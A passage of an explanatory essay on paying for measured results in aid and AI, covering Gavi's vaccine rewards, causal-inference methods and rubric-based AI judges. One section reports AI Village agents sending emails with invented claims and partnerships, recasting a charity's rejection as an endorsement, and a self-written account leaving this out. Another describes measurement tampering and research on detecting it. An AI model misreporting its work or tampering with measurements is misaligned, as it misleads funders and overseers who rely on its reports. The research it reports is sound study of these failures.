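The reports came from the governments' own clinics. In Sierra Leone, according to Innovations for Poverty Action, staff at 1,239 small clinics keep registers and tally sheets. These staff, the only people in the process who see the children, send monthly totals to district officials, who add them up and pass them to the ministry. Gavi had decent reasons for relying on such figures. It explained in 2008 that it had needed timely data and had wanted to strengthen governments' own systems instead of building parallel ones.

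*Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (Lim, Stein and colleagues, 2008) compared the official figures with household surveys, in which interviewers ask mothers or other carers about each child's vaccinations. In the 51 countries that received the payments, governments had reported 13.9 million additional immunised children, but the surveys implied 7.4 million, with an uncertainty range of 5.7 to 9.2 million. Gavi had paid out $290 million. At $20 per child, the survey figure would have justified about $150 million.

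The errors varied a lot between countries. The University of Washington, where the researchers worked, reported that six countries overstated their increase fourfold, ten overstated it more than twofold, 23 overstated it by less, and eight understated it. In Niger and Mali, official coverage was almost 100%, while survey estimates were closer to 50%.

Official figures had exceeded survey figures since at least the 1980s, so a gap alone would not show that Gavi's payments contributed to it. After allowing for differences between countries and between years, the researchers found that the gap was wider where Gavi was paying, and the difference was statistically significant.

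### Whether the gap means that anyone lied

Clinic records and surveys can disagree for innocent reasons, as the Center for Global Development's *New Lancet Article about GAVI Shows Need for Improved Monitoring* (2008) points out. Some mothers forget that a child has had all three doses, which makes the survey figure too low. In a mass campaign, health workers may vaccinate the same child twice, which makes the official figure too high. The true figure is probably somewhere in between. Stephen Lim, who led the Lancet study, said the researchers didn't know exactly why the figures differed, but suggested that the causes might include poor record-keeping and pressure on health workers to meet their supervisors' targets.

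Still, mothers' memories can explain why a gap exists but not why it widens when a donor starts paying by the child.

Gavi mostly disputed the size of the overpayment. In early 2009 it recalculated the rewards using coverage estimates from the World Health Organization (WHO) and UNICEF, and found a possible overpayment of $30–40 million to eight countries, which is still a lot to pay for vaccinations that may not have happened. Gavi objected that the researchers had mixed start-up grants with rewards, included two countries that never received a reward, and filled large gaps in the survey data with modelled values. Those complaints are fair, but the WHO and UNICEF estimates are not an independent check because they rely partly on governments' own reports, and Lim and colleagues had concluded that those estimates were too high as well.

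*The Political Economy of Bad Data* (Sandefur and Glassman, 2014) came closer to isolating the effect of the incentive by comparing DTP3 with the measles vaccine in African countries. Measles vaccination goes through much the same clinics and surveys, but Gavi's $20 payment depended on DTP3. According to slides for the paper, official DTP3 figures rose 4.6% faster than survey figures after 2000, and the gap grew by 2.3% more for DTP3 than for measles. This supports the suspicion about the payments, but it also suggests that roughly half of the divergence would have occurred without them, since the measles figures diverged too and Gavi did not pay for measles vaccination.

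Sandefur and Glassman also describe governments that were themselves misled. When funding for primary schools shifted from fees to a government grant per pupil, official enrolment figures diverged from survey estimates. Under such a grant, a school gets more money for every extra name on its register, and the ministry that adds up the registers may not know that some names are false. A donor can therefore get false data even when an honest ministry vouches for it.

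The best evidence on the other side is *Comparison of inflation of third dose diphtheria tetanus pertussis (DTP3) administrative coverage* (Dolan and MacNeil, 2017), which matched 71 surveys with official figures for 2009 to 2013. The official figures were higher for every vaccine, by a median of 27 percentage points for DTP3 and between 26 and 30 points for the others. DTP3 didn't stand out among countries eligible for Gavi's support either. This is good evidence against the idea that staff inflate DTP3 just because it is the most closely watched figure. It is much weaker evidence about the $20 payments, because the data begin after Gavi had suspended and revised the scheme, and because a comparison of levels can't show what happened when the payments began.

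### Surveys that disagree in the other direction

Markhof reports in *Did COVID-19 vaccination in Africa progress quicker than we thought?* that phone surveys in 36 low- and middle-income countries gave COVID-19 vaccination rates 47% higher on average than the official ones. Anyone who treated the surveys as the truth would have concluded that governments were understating how many people had been vaccinated.

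Part of the error was in the surveys. Interviewers tended to speak to whoever knew most about the household, often its head, so their samples had too many men and older people. In experiments in sub-Saharan Africa, choosing a household member at random, or asking one person about everybody in the household, reduced the gap between survey and official vaccination rates by 42% on average. Telling people which answer the interviewers expected made no difference. But a gap of 9 percentage points remained, when most of these countries had official vaccination rates of barely 15%.

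Markhof thinks the official records were incomplete or at least late. About two-thirds of countries in sub-Saharan Africa went at least two months without updating their figures, and many then added a large batch at once. Population estimates for each country also differed between sources, which in the worst cases changed the vaccination rate by 5 percentage points for the same number of vaccinated people. The district could easily have the same problem with its own population. If it has 1,400 malnourished children, its malnutrition rate is 14% with 10,000 young children but 11.7% with 12,000, and a poor district may not know which number is right.

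Surveys therefore don't deserve automatic trust, but they have an advantage for scoring because the interviewers gain nothing from a high figure. If a survey includes too many heads of household, it will probably have a similar error next year, whatever the donor pays, whereas errors in a clinic's reports may grow with the reward.

### What Gavi changed

Gavi suspended the payments in December 2008 and convened a group of experts. In March 2009, it reported that the experts had advised calculating rewards from the WHO and UNICEF estimates, and basing them partly on the share of children immunised instead of only on the number. Gavi resumed payments to all but seven countries and said it had found no misuse of funds. Development Today's *GAVI unfreezes payments. Key criticism remains unanswered* (2009) reports that the study's researchers complained that their key finding remained unaddressed.

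*GAVI Moves on Better Data Verification* (Victoria Fan and McQueston, 2014) describes later, stricter guidelines that required two household surveys every five years and an explanation of any discrepancy above 5%. Fan and McQueston welcomed the rules but doubted that checking alone would improve the clinics' records, since it might only reveal how bad they were.

Checking also put the poorest countries at a disadvantage, whether or not the payments led to more vaccinations. *Review of Gavi's Performance-Based Funding (PBF) Component of its Health System Strengthening* (Schäferhoff, Yamey and colleagues, 2018) examined the rewards for 2014 to 2017. Eleven of the 12 countries that started with DTP3 coverage of at least 90% earned a reward, compared with only five of the 19 that started lower.

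This was partly because countries above 90% only had to stay there, while the others had to improve. But poor data alone accounted for half of the refusals in 2017, and the countries least likely to pass the data check were often those with the weakest health systems. The district's authority would face the same dilemma. A remote clinic without working scales can't prove that the children it treats are recovering, so if the authority pays only for proven recoveries, the money will go elsewhere.

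### AI agents reporting on their own work

AI systems can write false reports too. AI Digest, a project that tracks what AI can do, runs the AI Village. In it, AI agents from several companies share a group chat, and each has a computer with internet access. On 20 October 2025, a staff member gave them a new goal: "Reduce global poverty as much as you can".

AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025) is a day-by-day account of AI agents pursuing that goal. It was written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and carries a warning that it may contain inaccuracies. The agents were 2025 models, and their developers have since released much more capable ones. The agents built a benefits screener, a web page where people could check whether they qualified for aid programmes. The working version covered more than 15 programmes in six countries. The agents planned to advertise it on Reddit, but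 Reddit blocked them, so they emailed charities instead. They spent the last day trying and failing to add two missing spaces to a settings file. By the deadline on 31 October, nobody had used the screener and no charity had adopted it, and the account concludes that the agents had no real-world impact.

Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, written for AI Digest, that four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails over two weeks, to charities about the screener and to journalists about a puzzle game from another goal. Most of the emails contained false claims, and only a few dozen reached anyone because the agents had invented most of the addresses.

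One charity, Heifer International, replied and turned the agents down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had "validated" the tool. In later emails, agents claimed that Heifer found it valuable, had tested it, or was deploying it around the world. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, by Kozobarich, an outside observer of the project, describes how the claim got into the agents' memory. Each agent regularly condenses its notes and then works from the condensed version, which may keep a conclusion but omit the doubts about it. Other agents can then pick up that conclusion. Agreement among several agents is therefore poor evidence that a report is true if they all got it from the same source.

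Tekofsky found no stated intention to deceive in the Claude models' reasoning about these emails. AI Digest later reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning, and Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports 64 cases in which an agent stated an intention to make something up and then did so. Whether an agent intended to deceive matters for understanding the models but much less for scoring them, because a funder who paid for each partner organisation the agents reported would have paid for Heifer either way.

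The AI-written account of the poverty goal has a similar problem. It praises the email campaign, mentions a handful of bounced messages, and leaves out the invented partnerships. It also repeats the claim that Heifer had at least reviewed the screener, although Tekofsky says both of Heifer's replies were explicit rejections. The model that wrote the account was also the first to present the rejection as an endorsement. A person scoring the agents from this account would correctly conclude that they had no impact, but would probably give them far too much credit for outreach.

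All of this comes from one run, in which the agents influenced one another, so it can't show how often such models invent results. The agents also differed. All seven emails that Gemini 2.5 Pro sent were truthful, and Tekofsky found that agents from late 2025 tended to be more truthful than earlier ones.

In spring 2026, newer agents were given a goal with a more reliable measure, raising money for Doctors Without Borders. They raised $510, compared with about $2,000 for charity the year before. In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky (2026) attributes the drop mainly to a smaller human audience, partly because people could no longer join the agents' chat, and considers the 2026 agents much more capable. According to AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*, another AI-written summary, the agents spent weeks celebrating that they had beaten the previous year's total, which they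 believed was $232. That figure came from a single fundraising page, and a staff member had to tell them the total was $1,984.

Donors' money went directly to the charity, so the agents could be wrong about the target but couldn't increase the total by exaggerating it. Donations are therefore a much safer basis for a score than reported partnerships. However, money raised is only an input, and $510 in a charity's account doesn't show whether anybody's health improved.

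### A picture of a full granary

Even if independent people collect the data, somebody can interfere with their instruments. Suppose the authority puts a camera in each of the district's grain stores and scores the AI planner on how full the stores look. If somebody hangs a large photograph of a full granary in front of the camera in an empty store, the store will look full even though the camera works and nobody has filed a false report.

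*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) calls falsifying the data used for scoring *measurement tampering*, and distinguishes it from *reward tampering*, in which an AI system changes its reward function or the process that calculates the reward. Engineers can put the reward code out of the system's reach, as they can with the test files in a coding task, but they can't do the same with a grain store, because the system's plans are meant to fill it.

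An AI planner could end up using the photograph without any concept of cheating. GreaterWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* quotes a 2021 report in which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) described how this could happen. One part of the system predicts what the cameras will show, and another searches for actions that lead to good-looking predictions. If the search is wide enough, some of the actions it finds will change the picture instead of the store, and a photograph is much cheaper than 100 tonnes of grain. To predict the image correctly, the model must account for the photograph somewhere in its calculations, even though the cameras don't show that it is fake. ARC asks how to extract that information from the model.

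ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* suggests a way to use this, with a diamond in a vault as its example. Applied to the granary, the method would start with stores that people have inspected, where the model predicts an image of grain because there is grain in front of the camera. For each new store, researchers would check whether the same explanation accounts for the model's prediction. It would not if the prediction depended on a photograph. But ARC did not yet have an adequate definition of an "explanation", and thought there was a good chance that finding an explanation for a real model would be impossible.

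*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) builds four sets of examples to test simpler detectors. One set contains short programs in which a "robber" may remove a diamond from a vault. Three measurements then record how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether the vault's printed description mentions a diamond. In some programs the diamond is gone but all three measurements still indicate one, for instance because the robber left an equally hard rock and other code faked the remaining two readings. The researchers trained a model to predict the measurements and then tried to turn it into a detector of fakes. They gave it confirmed answers only for easy programs without tampering.

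One of the more successful methods trained a detector on cases where the measurements disagreed. In the granary, the camera would show grain while a scale under the floor read zero. The detector can learn from these failed attempts what tampering looks like inside the model, then search for the same signs when all the instruments agree.

Four methods beat the simple baselines on the vault programs, but none matched a detector trained on the true answers. The baselines did better than the new methods on another set, where the task was to judge whether code that passed its tests was really correct. The researchers built the tampering into the examples, so the results may not carry over to an AI system that finds its own way to tamper.

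Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested a wider range of detectors on a related problem. They trained two language models to answer correctly when a question came with certain names and to use a faulty rule when it came with other names. The detectors learned from easy questions with normal answers, then had to spot the faulty rule on harder ones. Some did very well, especially on arithmetic, but none worked across all models and tasks. For one model, the average scores on every kind of task except arithmetic were below 0.8, and many were close to 0.5, the score expected from guessing.

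A score of 0.8 means that, given one normal case and one anomalous case, the detector ranks the anomalous one as more suspicious 80% of the time. Suppose 100 stores look full on camera and five of them are fakes. On average, the detector would rank 19 of the 95 genuine stores as more suspicious than a given fake. Its ranking would help inspectors decide where to go first, perhaps alongside random audits, but the authority could hardly use it to justify withholding a supplier's payment. Johnston and colleagues also think the technique may be useful when little is at stake but needs to improve before anyone relies on it when more is at stake.

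*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes a newer method, which compares outputs by how far they depend on the same internal parameters of the model. Like the others, it needs a trusted set of examples in which the model behaved normally, so somebody would still have to inspect some of the granaries. These detectors also look for traces of tampering inside the AI model. If a storekeeper sells the grain and puts up the photograph without any sign of it reaching the model, the detectors will find nothing, and the authority will learn that the store is empty only when somebody goes inside.

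## Crediting a system only with the change it caused

Even if the health authority weighs every child on its own scales and confirms the fall in malnutrition from 20% to 14%, it doesn't know how much of the fall the AI system caused. Grain may have become cheaper, or a charity may have opened a clinic.

The *causal effect* of the system is the difference between the outcome with the system and the outcome without it, in the same district over the same year. Nobody can observe the outcome without it, called the *counterfactual*, because it never happened. Michigan Public (2026) quotes Njeri, a clinician in Nairobi who found signs of a heart defect in an infant and credits an AI tool that checks her work. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," she says. She may well be right, but nobody can rerun the visit without the tool. For a group of patients, researchers can at least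 make a comparison with a similar group that didn't have the tool.

Suppose that malnutrition fell from 20% to 17% in comparable districts that didn't use the system. If the district would also have reached 17% without it, the system accounts for 3 of the 6 points:

corrected score = (rate without the system − rate with it) / (starting rate − target rate) = (17 − 14) / (20 − 5) = 3/15 = 20%

The score falls from 40% to 20%, and the system gets credit for 300 fewer malnourished children instead of 600. The correction can also raise a score. If a drought had raised malnutrition to 26% in the other districts while it stayed at 20% in this one, the uncorrected score would be 0% and the corrected score would be 40%.

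"Without the system" also needs a definition. If human planners ran the aid in the comparable districts, the 3 points are what the AI system adds to human planning. If nobody planned the aid there, the 3 points include gains that any competent office would have achieved. A ministry deciding whether to replace its planners needs the comparison with human planners.

### Drawing lots

Uckat's *Non-experimental Methods* lists two tempting but unreliable comparisons. The first is between results before and after an intervention. The uncorrected 40% relies on this comparison, as does the "return on flourishing" formula of Ruan and colleagues, although they intend it to measure a counterfactual contribution. The second is between participants and non-participants. If the best-run districts adopt an AI planner first, they will probably improve faster than the rest whether or not the planner helps.

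A *randomised trial* deals with both problems. The authority could choose 20 of its 40 villages by lot to follow the AI system's plan, keep the rest on the old office's plan, and compare malnutrition a year later. Villages with good nurses or wet fields are equally likely to be in either group. Chance can still make the groups differ, but statisticians can calculate how large such differences are likely to be.

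The authority has to draw villages instead of children because a plan covers a whole village. This weakens the test because children in one village share a well and a harvest, so 40 villages of 250 children provide much less information than 10,000 children with no connection to one another.

### Comparing changes over time

If the whole district has already adopted the system, it is too late to draw lots. The corrected score above used the usual alternative, *difference-in-differences*, which American Institutes for Research's *Difference in differences* (2024) sets out as a small table. For the district, it looks like this:

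| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| District with the system | 20% | 14% | −6 points |
| Comparable districts | 20% | 17% | −3 points |
| Difference between the changes | | | −3 points |

The groups don't have to start at the same level. Comparable districts that went from 24% to 21% would give the same answer. But the method assumes *parallel trends*, which the World Bank's *When your difference-in-differences has too many differences* describes as both groups changing equally, on average, without the programme. The authority can check whether the districts moved together in earlier years. If they did, the assumption is more believable, but still unproven for the year in question.

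The assumption commonly fails when officials adopt a new system because things have just gone badly. Suppose a measles outbreak had pushed the district up to 20%, while the other districts were at 20% every year. The district might then have recovered to 15% without help. If so, the system's effect is 1 point and its score is 7%.

The correction also makes the score noisier, since it combines four survey results instead of two. If each survey weighed a random sample of 1,000 children, the 6-point fall would have a margin of error of about 3 points, so the authority could be confident that malnutrition had fallen. The 3-point effect would have a margin of about 4.5 points, so the corrected score could be anywhere from roughly −10% to 50%, which makes it a poor basis for payment.

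### Countries on either side of $1,000

A *cut-off design*, or regression discontinuity, is possible when a rule gives help to everyone on one side of a cut-off. If a ministry gave the AI planner to every district with malnutrition above 15%, researchers could compare districts at 15.5% with districts at 14.5%, which should otherwise be similar. The comparison is valid only if officials can't manipulate their figures to change which side of the cut-off their district falls on.

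Dykstra, Glassman and colleagues applied this design to Gavi in *The Impact of Gavi on Vaccination Rates* (2015). Gavi initially limited its aid to countries whose national income in 1998 was at most $1,000 per person. Ukraine qualified with $980, while the Philippines had $1,050 and didn't. In 2000, Ukraine vaccinated 4% of infants against hepatitis B and the Philippines 7%. By 2005, those rates had risen to 97% in Ukraine and 49% in the Philippines.

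A before-and-after comparison would credit Gavi with raising vaccination coverage in Ukraine by 93 percentage points. The comparison with the Philippines in 2005 reduces that to 48. In 2004 Gavi had sent Ukraine enough vaccine for 81% of its infants, 33 points more than the 48 credited to it. The extra doses either went to waste or replaced vaccinations Ukraine would have provided anyway.

Two countries could differ for many reasons, so the researchers used data from many countries for 2000 to 2013. They fitted a line relating income to vaccination on each side of the threshold and looked for a jump between the lines at the threshold. For hepatitis B there was almost none. A typical country just poor enough to qualify received enough vaccine for 66% of its infants each year, but the aid led to an estimated 0.9% more of them being vaccinated. The researchers found little sign of waste near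 the threshold, so most of the aid seems to have displaced the countries' own efforts. The results for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough were similar, and over-reporting can't explain them because it would have made Gavi's effect look larger.

Sending newer, more expensive vaccines had a larger effect on coverage. For Hib, a bacterium that causes meningitis and pneumonia, one model implied that sending enough doses for every infant raised coverage by 72 percentage points. But that model needed extra assumptions, and the result was only weakly significant.

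Gavi may still have achieved something with the cheaper vaccines. The hepatitis B estimate is imprecise enough to allow for a gain of 20 points. It also covers only the richest countries that qualified, which were the most able to buy vaccines themselves. Gavi may have made a much larger difference in the poorest countries, where a cut-off design has no comparison group. And a government that saves money on vaccines can spend it on something else useful, which wouldn't show up in vaccination rates.

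The study more seriously undermines Gavi's own claim that it had helped to immunise an additional 440 million children. That figure is a causal effect only if vaccination rates would have stayed the same without Gavi. But hepatitis B coverage rose by about 43 percentage points in countries just above the income threshold, which generally got no Gavi aid.

### Trials of AI in clinics and classrooms

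AI Consult, the tool Njeri used, reads a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the first study of the tool, by OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs the Nairobi clinics where Njeri works. Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* reports that across nearly 40,000 visits, clinicians using it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. But errors are an intermediate measure, because patients may recover despite a mistake or stay ill despite good care.

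A later randomised trial measured patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool in 2025, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts, which occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it.

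After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with an uncertainty range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the result because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic, for example, had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the other. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the true effect could be zero.

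The tool did much better on an intermediate step, though. Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits were clearly more likely to find the treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had AI help. A funder would call the tool a success based on treatment plans, but couldn't tell from recoveries whether it had helped. On the district's own problem, there was no sign of a benefit by either standard. Clinicians diagnosed acute malnutrition in 38% of the young children assessed in the AI group and 36% in the other.

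I wouldn't read this as evidence that such tools don't help patients. Treatment rarely failed in either group, so there was little room to improve, and the tool used GPT-4o, now an old model. Clinicians also often disregarded its advice. In 1,000 cases where it raised its most serious alert, experts rated 92% of its advice as at least mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed it fully in only 20%. Researchers would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths and hospital stays, the outcomes that matter most.

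Trials in education have found clearer effects, partly because every student can take a test. For *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), Google and its partner Fab AI randomly assigned 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone, with 1,763 students, to ordinary lessons or to lessons that used Google's Gemini model about half the time. After eight weeks, the Gemini classes scored 0.258 standard deviations higher on a test that an outside company wrote. That would move a student from the middle of the class to the 60th percentile. The range of uncertainty was wide, from 0.027 to 0.488.

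Stronger students gained more. The fitted trend implies a gain of only about 0.06 for a student who began one standard deviation below average, so a score that averages over students would hide how little the tool helped those furthest behind.

A six-week AI tutoring programme in Nigeria raised test scores by about 0.3 standard deviations, according to the World Bank's *From chalkboards to chatbots*. But the test covered digital skills and knowledge of AI as well as English, and six weeks with a chatbot gave students an obvious advantage on those parts. The gain in English alone was 0.23 standard deviations.

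Test scores are an outcome if the goal is learning, but only an intermediate step if the goal is to reduce poverty. It would also be risky to extrapolate a gain from a few weeks to a whole school career. *One Click Away* (2026) reports gains of just 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations per school year in a two-year trial of the AI tutor Khanmigo in 18 American schools, though the students and lessons were very different.

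Trials of aid programmes that use AI often don't test the AI. In Togo, an algorithm used mobile phone records to find the poorest people, and researchers then randomly chose which of 49,083 eligible people would get cash immediately. *Mobile Phone Data Compared to Household Surveys*, a summary from the research network J-PAL, reports that the cash improved food security by 0.064 standard deviations. To credit the algorithm with any improvement, the researchers would have had to compare it with another way of choosing recipients.

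### Effects that the comparison misses

All of these methods assume that the system doesn't affect the comparison group. In the Penda trial, clinicians with and without the tool worked in the same buildings and could pick up good habits from one another, which would make the tool's effect look smaller than it was. Gavi's bulk buying may have lowered vaccine prices for countries that didn't qualify for its aid, which would also make Gavi's effect look smaller.

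The error is worse when a system harms the comparison group, because the harm then counts in its favour. Suppose the district's AI system hires nurses away from the comparison district, a neighbour of the same size. Without the system, malnutrition would have been 16% in both districts. With it, the rate is 14% in the district and 17% next door. The authority would credit the system with the 3-point difference, or 300 fewer malnourished children. But the district has 200 fewer and the neighbour has 100 more, so the net reduction is only 100. The authority would notice the harm only if it also compared both districts with places too far away to lose nurses.

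Aid can also bring a benefit forward without adding to it. A family that gets cash early might have less later, so a survey soon after the payment would exaggerate the benefit. In *Fast Action for Floods*, Christian, Dunsch and colleagues (2025) tested this in Bangladesh and Nepal by giving some households cash within days of a flood and others the same help months later. Early payment improved food security and well-being overall, so it did more than change when households benefited.

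### Splitting credit between two systems

Suppose the district used two AI systems, a planner that sends out mobile teams and a forecaster that predicts where food will run short. Together they reduced the number of malnourished children by 300. The planner alone would have reduced it by only 100, because without forecasts it would have sent many teams to the wrong villages. The forecaster alone would not have reduced it at all, since nobody would have acted on its forecasts.

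If each system gets credit for what would be lost without it, the planner gets 300 and the forecaster 200. That makes 500, although there are only 300 children to account for. The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, avoids this by imagining that the systems arrive one at a time and averaging what each adds over every possible order:

| Order of arrival | Planner adds | Forecaster adds |
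|---|---|---|
| Planner, then forecaster | 100 | 200 |
| Forecaster, then planner | 300 | 0 |
| Average | 200 | 100 |

The shares now add up to 300. The planner gets credit for about 13 percentage points of the district's corrected score of 20%, and the forecaster for about 7.

This is a reasonable way to divide a payment, but the authority shouldn't use it to decide whether to keep the forecaster, because dropping it would mean 200 more malnourished children, not 100. The shares also depend on who is on the list. If neither system could have achieved anything without the nurses, and the nurses count as a third contributor, the planner and the nurses get credit for about 117 children each and the forecaster for about 67. The planner's credit falls by over 40%, even though its work hasn't changed. A supplier can therefore make its system look better by leaving people off the list. In Sierra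 Leone, however, Google acknowledged that the teachers had been as essential to the gains as Gemini.

The authority also needs to know what each combination would have achieved. With two systems, it could divide its villages into four groups that use neither system, only the first, only the second, or both. Ten contributors would require 1,024 groups, so in practice most of the numbers would come from a model or from guesswork.

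### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

A trial of the planner takes a year to produce a malnutrition rate, and its effects on schooling or earnings would take decades. Researchers therefore often predict the late outcome from early indicators, which they call *surrogates*. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several of them. The district could do it in three steps:

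1. Use old records from other places to relate early indicators to the late outcome. Suppose each extra percentage point of children with a varied diet after three months went with 0.2 points less malnutrition at the end of the year, and each point less diarrhoea went with 0.3 points less.
2. Run a trial for three months and measure the early effects. Suppose varied diets are 6 points more common in the AI system's villages, and diarrhoea is 4 points less common.
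3. Combine the two. The predicted effect on malnutrition is 6 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.4 points, for a score of 2.4/15, or 16%.

This requires a sound trial, and the old relationship must also hold in the new setting. It might not hold if the records come from programmes that people planned and an AI system improves diets in some other way. The method also requires *surrogacy*, which means that once the early indicators are known, the prediction would not improve if we also knew whether a village used the system. If the system also gets therapeutic food to the thinnest children without changing either indicator, the prediction will be too low. If villages with varied diets in the old records also had better clinics, the 0.2 includes some of the clinics' effect, and the prediction will probably be too high.

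The prediction can even have the wrong sign, which *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) calls the *surrogate paradox*. For example, free grain might improve diets within three months but sharply lower the price local farmers get for their crops. The farmers might then plant less, leaving more children malnourished a year later.

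The method has worked well in some tests. Athey and colleagues applied it to a job-training programme in California, where six quarters of data were enough to predict the effect on employment over nine years. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports that across 200 experiments at Netflix, predictions from 14 days of data led to the same statistical conclusion as 63 days of data about 95% of the time. However, the predictions identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that the full data showed were worth launching.

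Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, ran the test most relevant to the district, using nine long trials of programmes such as cash grants and deworming in poorer countries. The predictions underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, which is large compared with the cash's whole effect on food security in Togo, 0.064. They suggest treating the prediction as a reasonable lower bound. A lower bound is fine for deciding whether a programme works at all, but less so for choosing between two. They found some evidence that the error is smaller for simpler programmes, so a complex plan could score lower than a simple one that does less good.

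More accurate prediction models did not estimate effects more accurately. Reich (2026), in *Prediction decomposition for causal analysis*, explains how this can happen. A model could predict a village's malnutrition rate very well from the previous year's rate and the village's distance to the road. But no aid programme changes either of those, so the model would predict the same rate with or without the programme, and the estimated effect would be zero. Reich suggests checking whether a model can track changes in the same people over time, even where there is no programme. A model that fails this check is unlikely to detect the effects of aid, and one that passes may still miss them.

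Phone records in Togo were good at showing who was poor. But *Estimating impact with surveys versus digital traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2025) reports that when researchers used the records to predict how people were doing after cash payments, most of the estimated effects were not statistically significant. The estimates came close to the survey results only once the researchers added outcome data from after the payments, which required calling people to ask whether they had enough to eat.

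## Scoring with rubrics and AI judges

A three-month trial with surrogates is still far too slow for training. An AI planner might write 100,000 plans for the district while it learns, and it needs scores within seconds or minutes so it can adjust before writing the next batch. The health authority could instead score each plan on how good it looks to a reader. No nutritionist can read 100,000 plans, so the authority would probably use another AI model as the judge. The score then measures the quality of the plan, in the hope that good plans lead to good results.

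### Criteria, weights and a judge

Two nutritionists may disagree about whether a plan is good, but they will disagree less about whether it says what to do in a flood. A *rubric* breaks the large question into small ones of this kind. It is a list of written criteria, each with a weight, and a *judge*, usually a language model, decides whether the work meets each one. Experts can write the rubric, or a language model can write a new one for every task. A rubric for the district might look like this:

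| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Names the villages with the most malnourished children and explains how food will reach them | +8 |
| States how much therapeutic food each clinic needs | +6 |
| States what staff should do if the main road floods | +4 |
| Commits to weighing a random sample of children after three months | +2 |
| Takes food from clinics that are already treating children | −5 |

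The last weight is negative because the criterion describes something a plan should not do. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give credit for every positive criterion that the work meets and every negative one that it avoids:

score = (Σ w × g over positive criteria + Σ |w| × (1 − g) over negative criteria) / Σ |w| over all criteria

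Here *w* is a criterion's weight, |*w*| is its absolute value, and *g* is 1 if the judge decides the criterion is true of the work and 0 if not. Suppose a plan does everything on the list except mention floods, and doesn't take food from the clinics. It scores (8 + 6 + 2 + 5)/25 = 0.84. If it did take food from the clinics, it would score 16/25 = 0.64.

A blank page scores 5/25, or 0.2, because it avoids the penalty for taking food. This is harmless in Mahmoud and colleagues' training method, which compares several answers to the same request, because the same amount is added to every answer's score. But it is misleading in a measure of achievement, and a larger penalty makes it worse. If the authority raised the penalty from 5 to 100 to rule out plans that take food from a clinic, the blank page would score 100/120, or 0.83. Real benchmarks have had similar faults. Caban (2026), in *Measurement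 Without Validity*, cites a finding that agents that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline-booking tasks.

The authority could instead subtract the penalties, count any total below zero as zero, and divide by the highest possible total. The blank page would score 0, and the plan without the flood paragraph would score 16/20, or 0.80. But with a penalty of 100, any plan that took the clinics' food would also score 0, so the authority could no longer use the score to tell a harmful plan from a useless one.

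### HealthBench

OpenAI built HealthBench to score how well language models handle conversations about health. One reason for such a test is that models that excel in multiple-choice exams have struggled to gather the right information and follow clinical guidelines, according to *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, a study from Kenya. OpenAI developed HealthBench with 262 physicians across 60 countries, and it has 5,000 conversations, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). The conversations cover seven themes. Physicians wrote the rubrics, and the criteria fall under five headings, including accuracy, completeness and communication.

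A chart from OpenAI shows scores rising from 32.0% for GPT-4o to 67.2% for GPT-5 in its "thinking" mode. On a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, they rose from 0 to 46.2%. But on a version restricted to criteria that at least two physicians had validated, GPT-4o scored 88.7% and GPT-5 95.7%. The size of the gap between the two models therefore depends on which criteria the scorer keeps. Averages also hide bad answers. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that worst-case performance was a third lower, and that models remained unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information.

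Newer models are usually scored on HealthBench Professional. Wizwand's leaderboard, *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional*, lists scores of 43.7 for physician-written answers, 48.1 for GPT-5.4 and 59 for ChatGPT for Clinicians. The software company Vellum reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63.4% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60.9%, after an adjustment for length.

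These scores don't establish that the models give better advice than physicians. GPT-5.4 judged the physicians' answers, and AI judges may favour AI-written text. A rubric also rewards coverage, so a physician who answers a question correctly in three lines may miss criteria that a longer answer happens to meet.

### The Flourishing AI Benchmark

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a much more abstract objective. Its Flourishing AI Benchmark scores language models on seven dimensions of a good life: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. Gloo, a US technology company that works with churches, directed the research.

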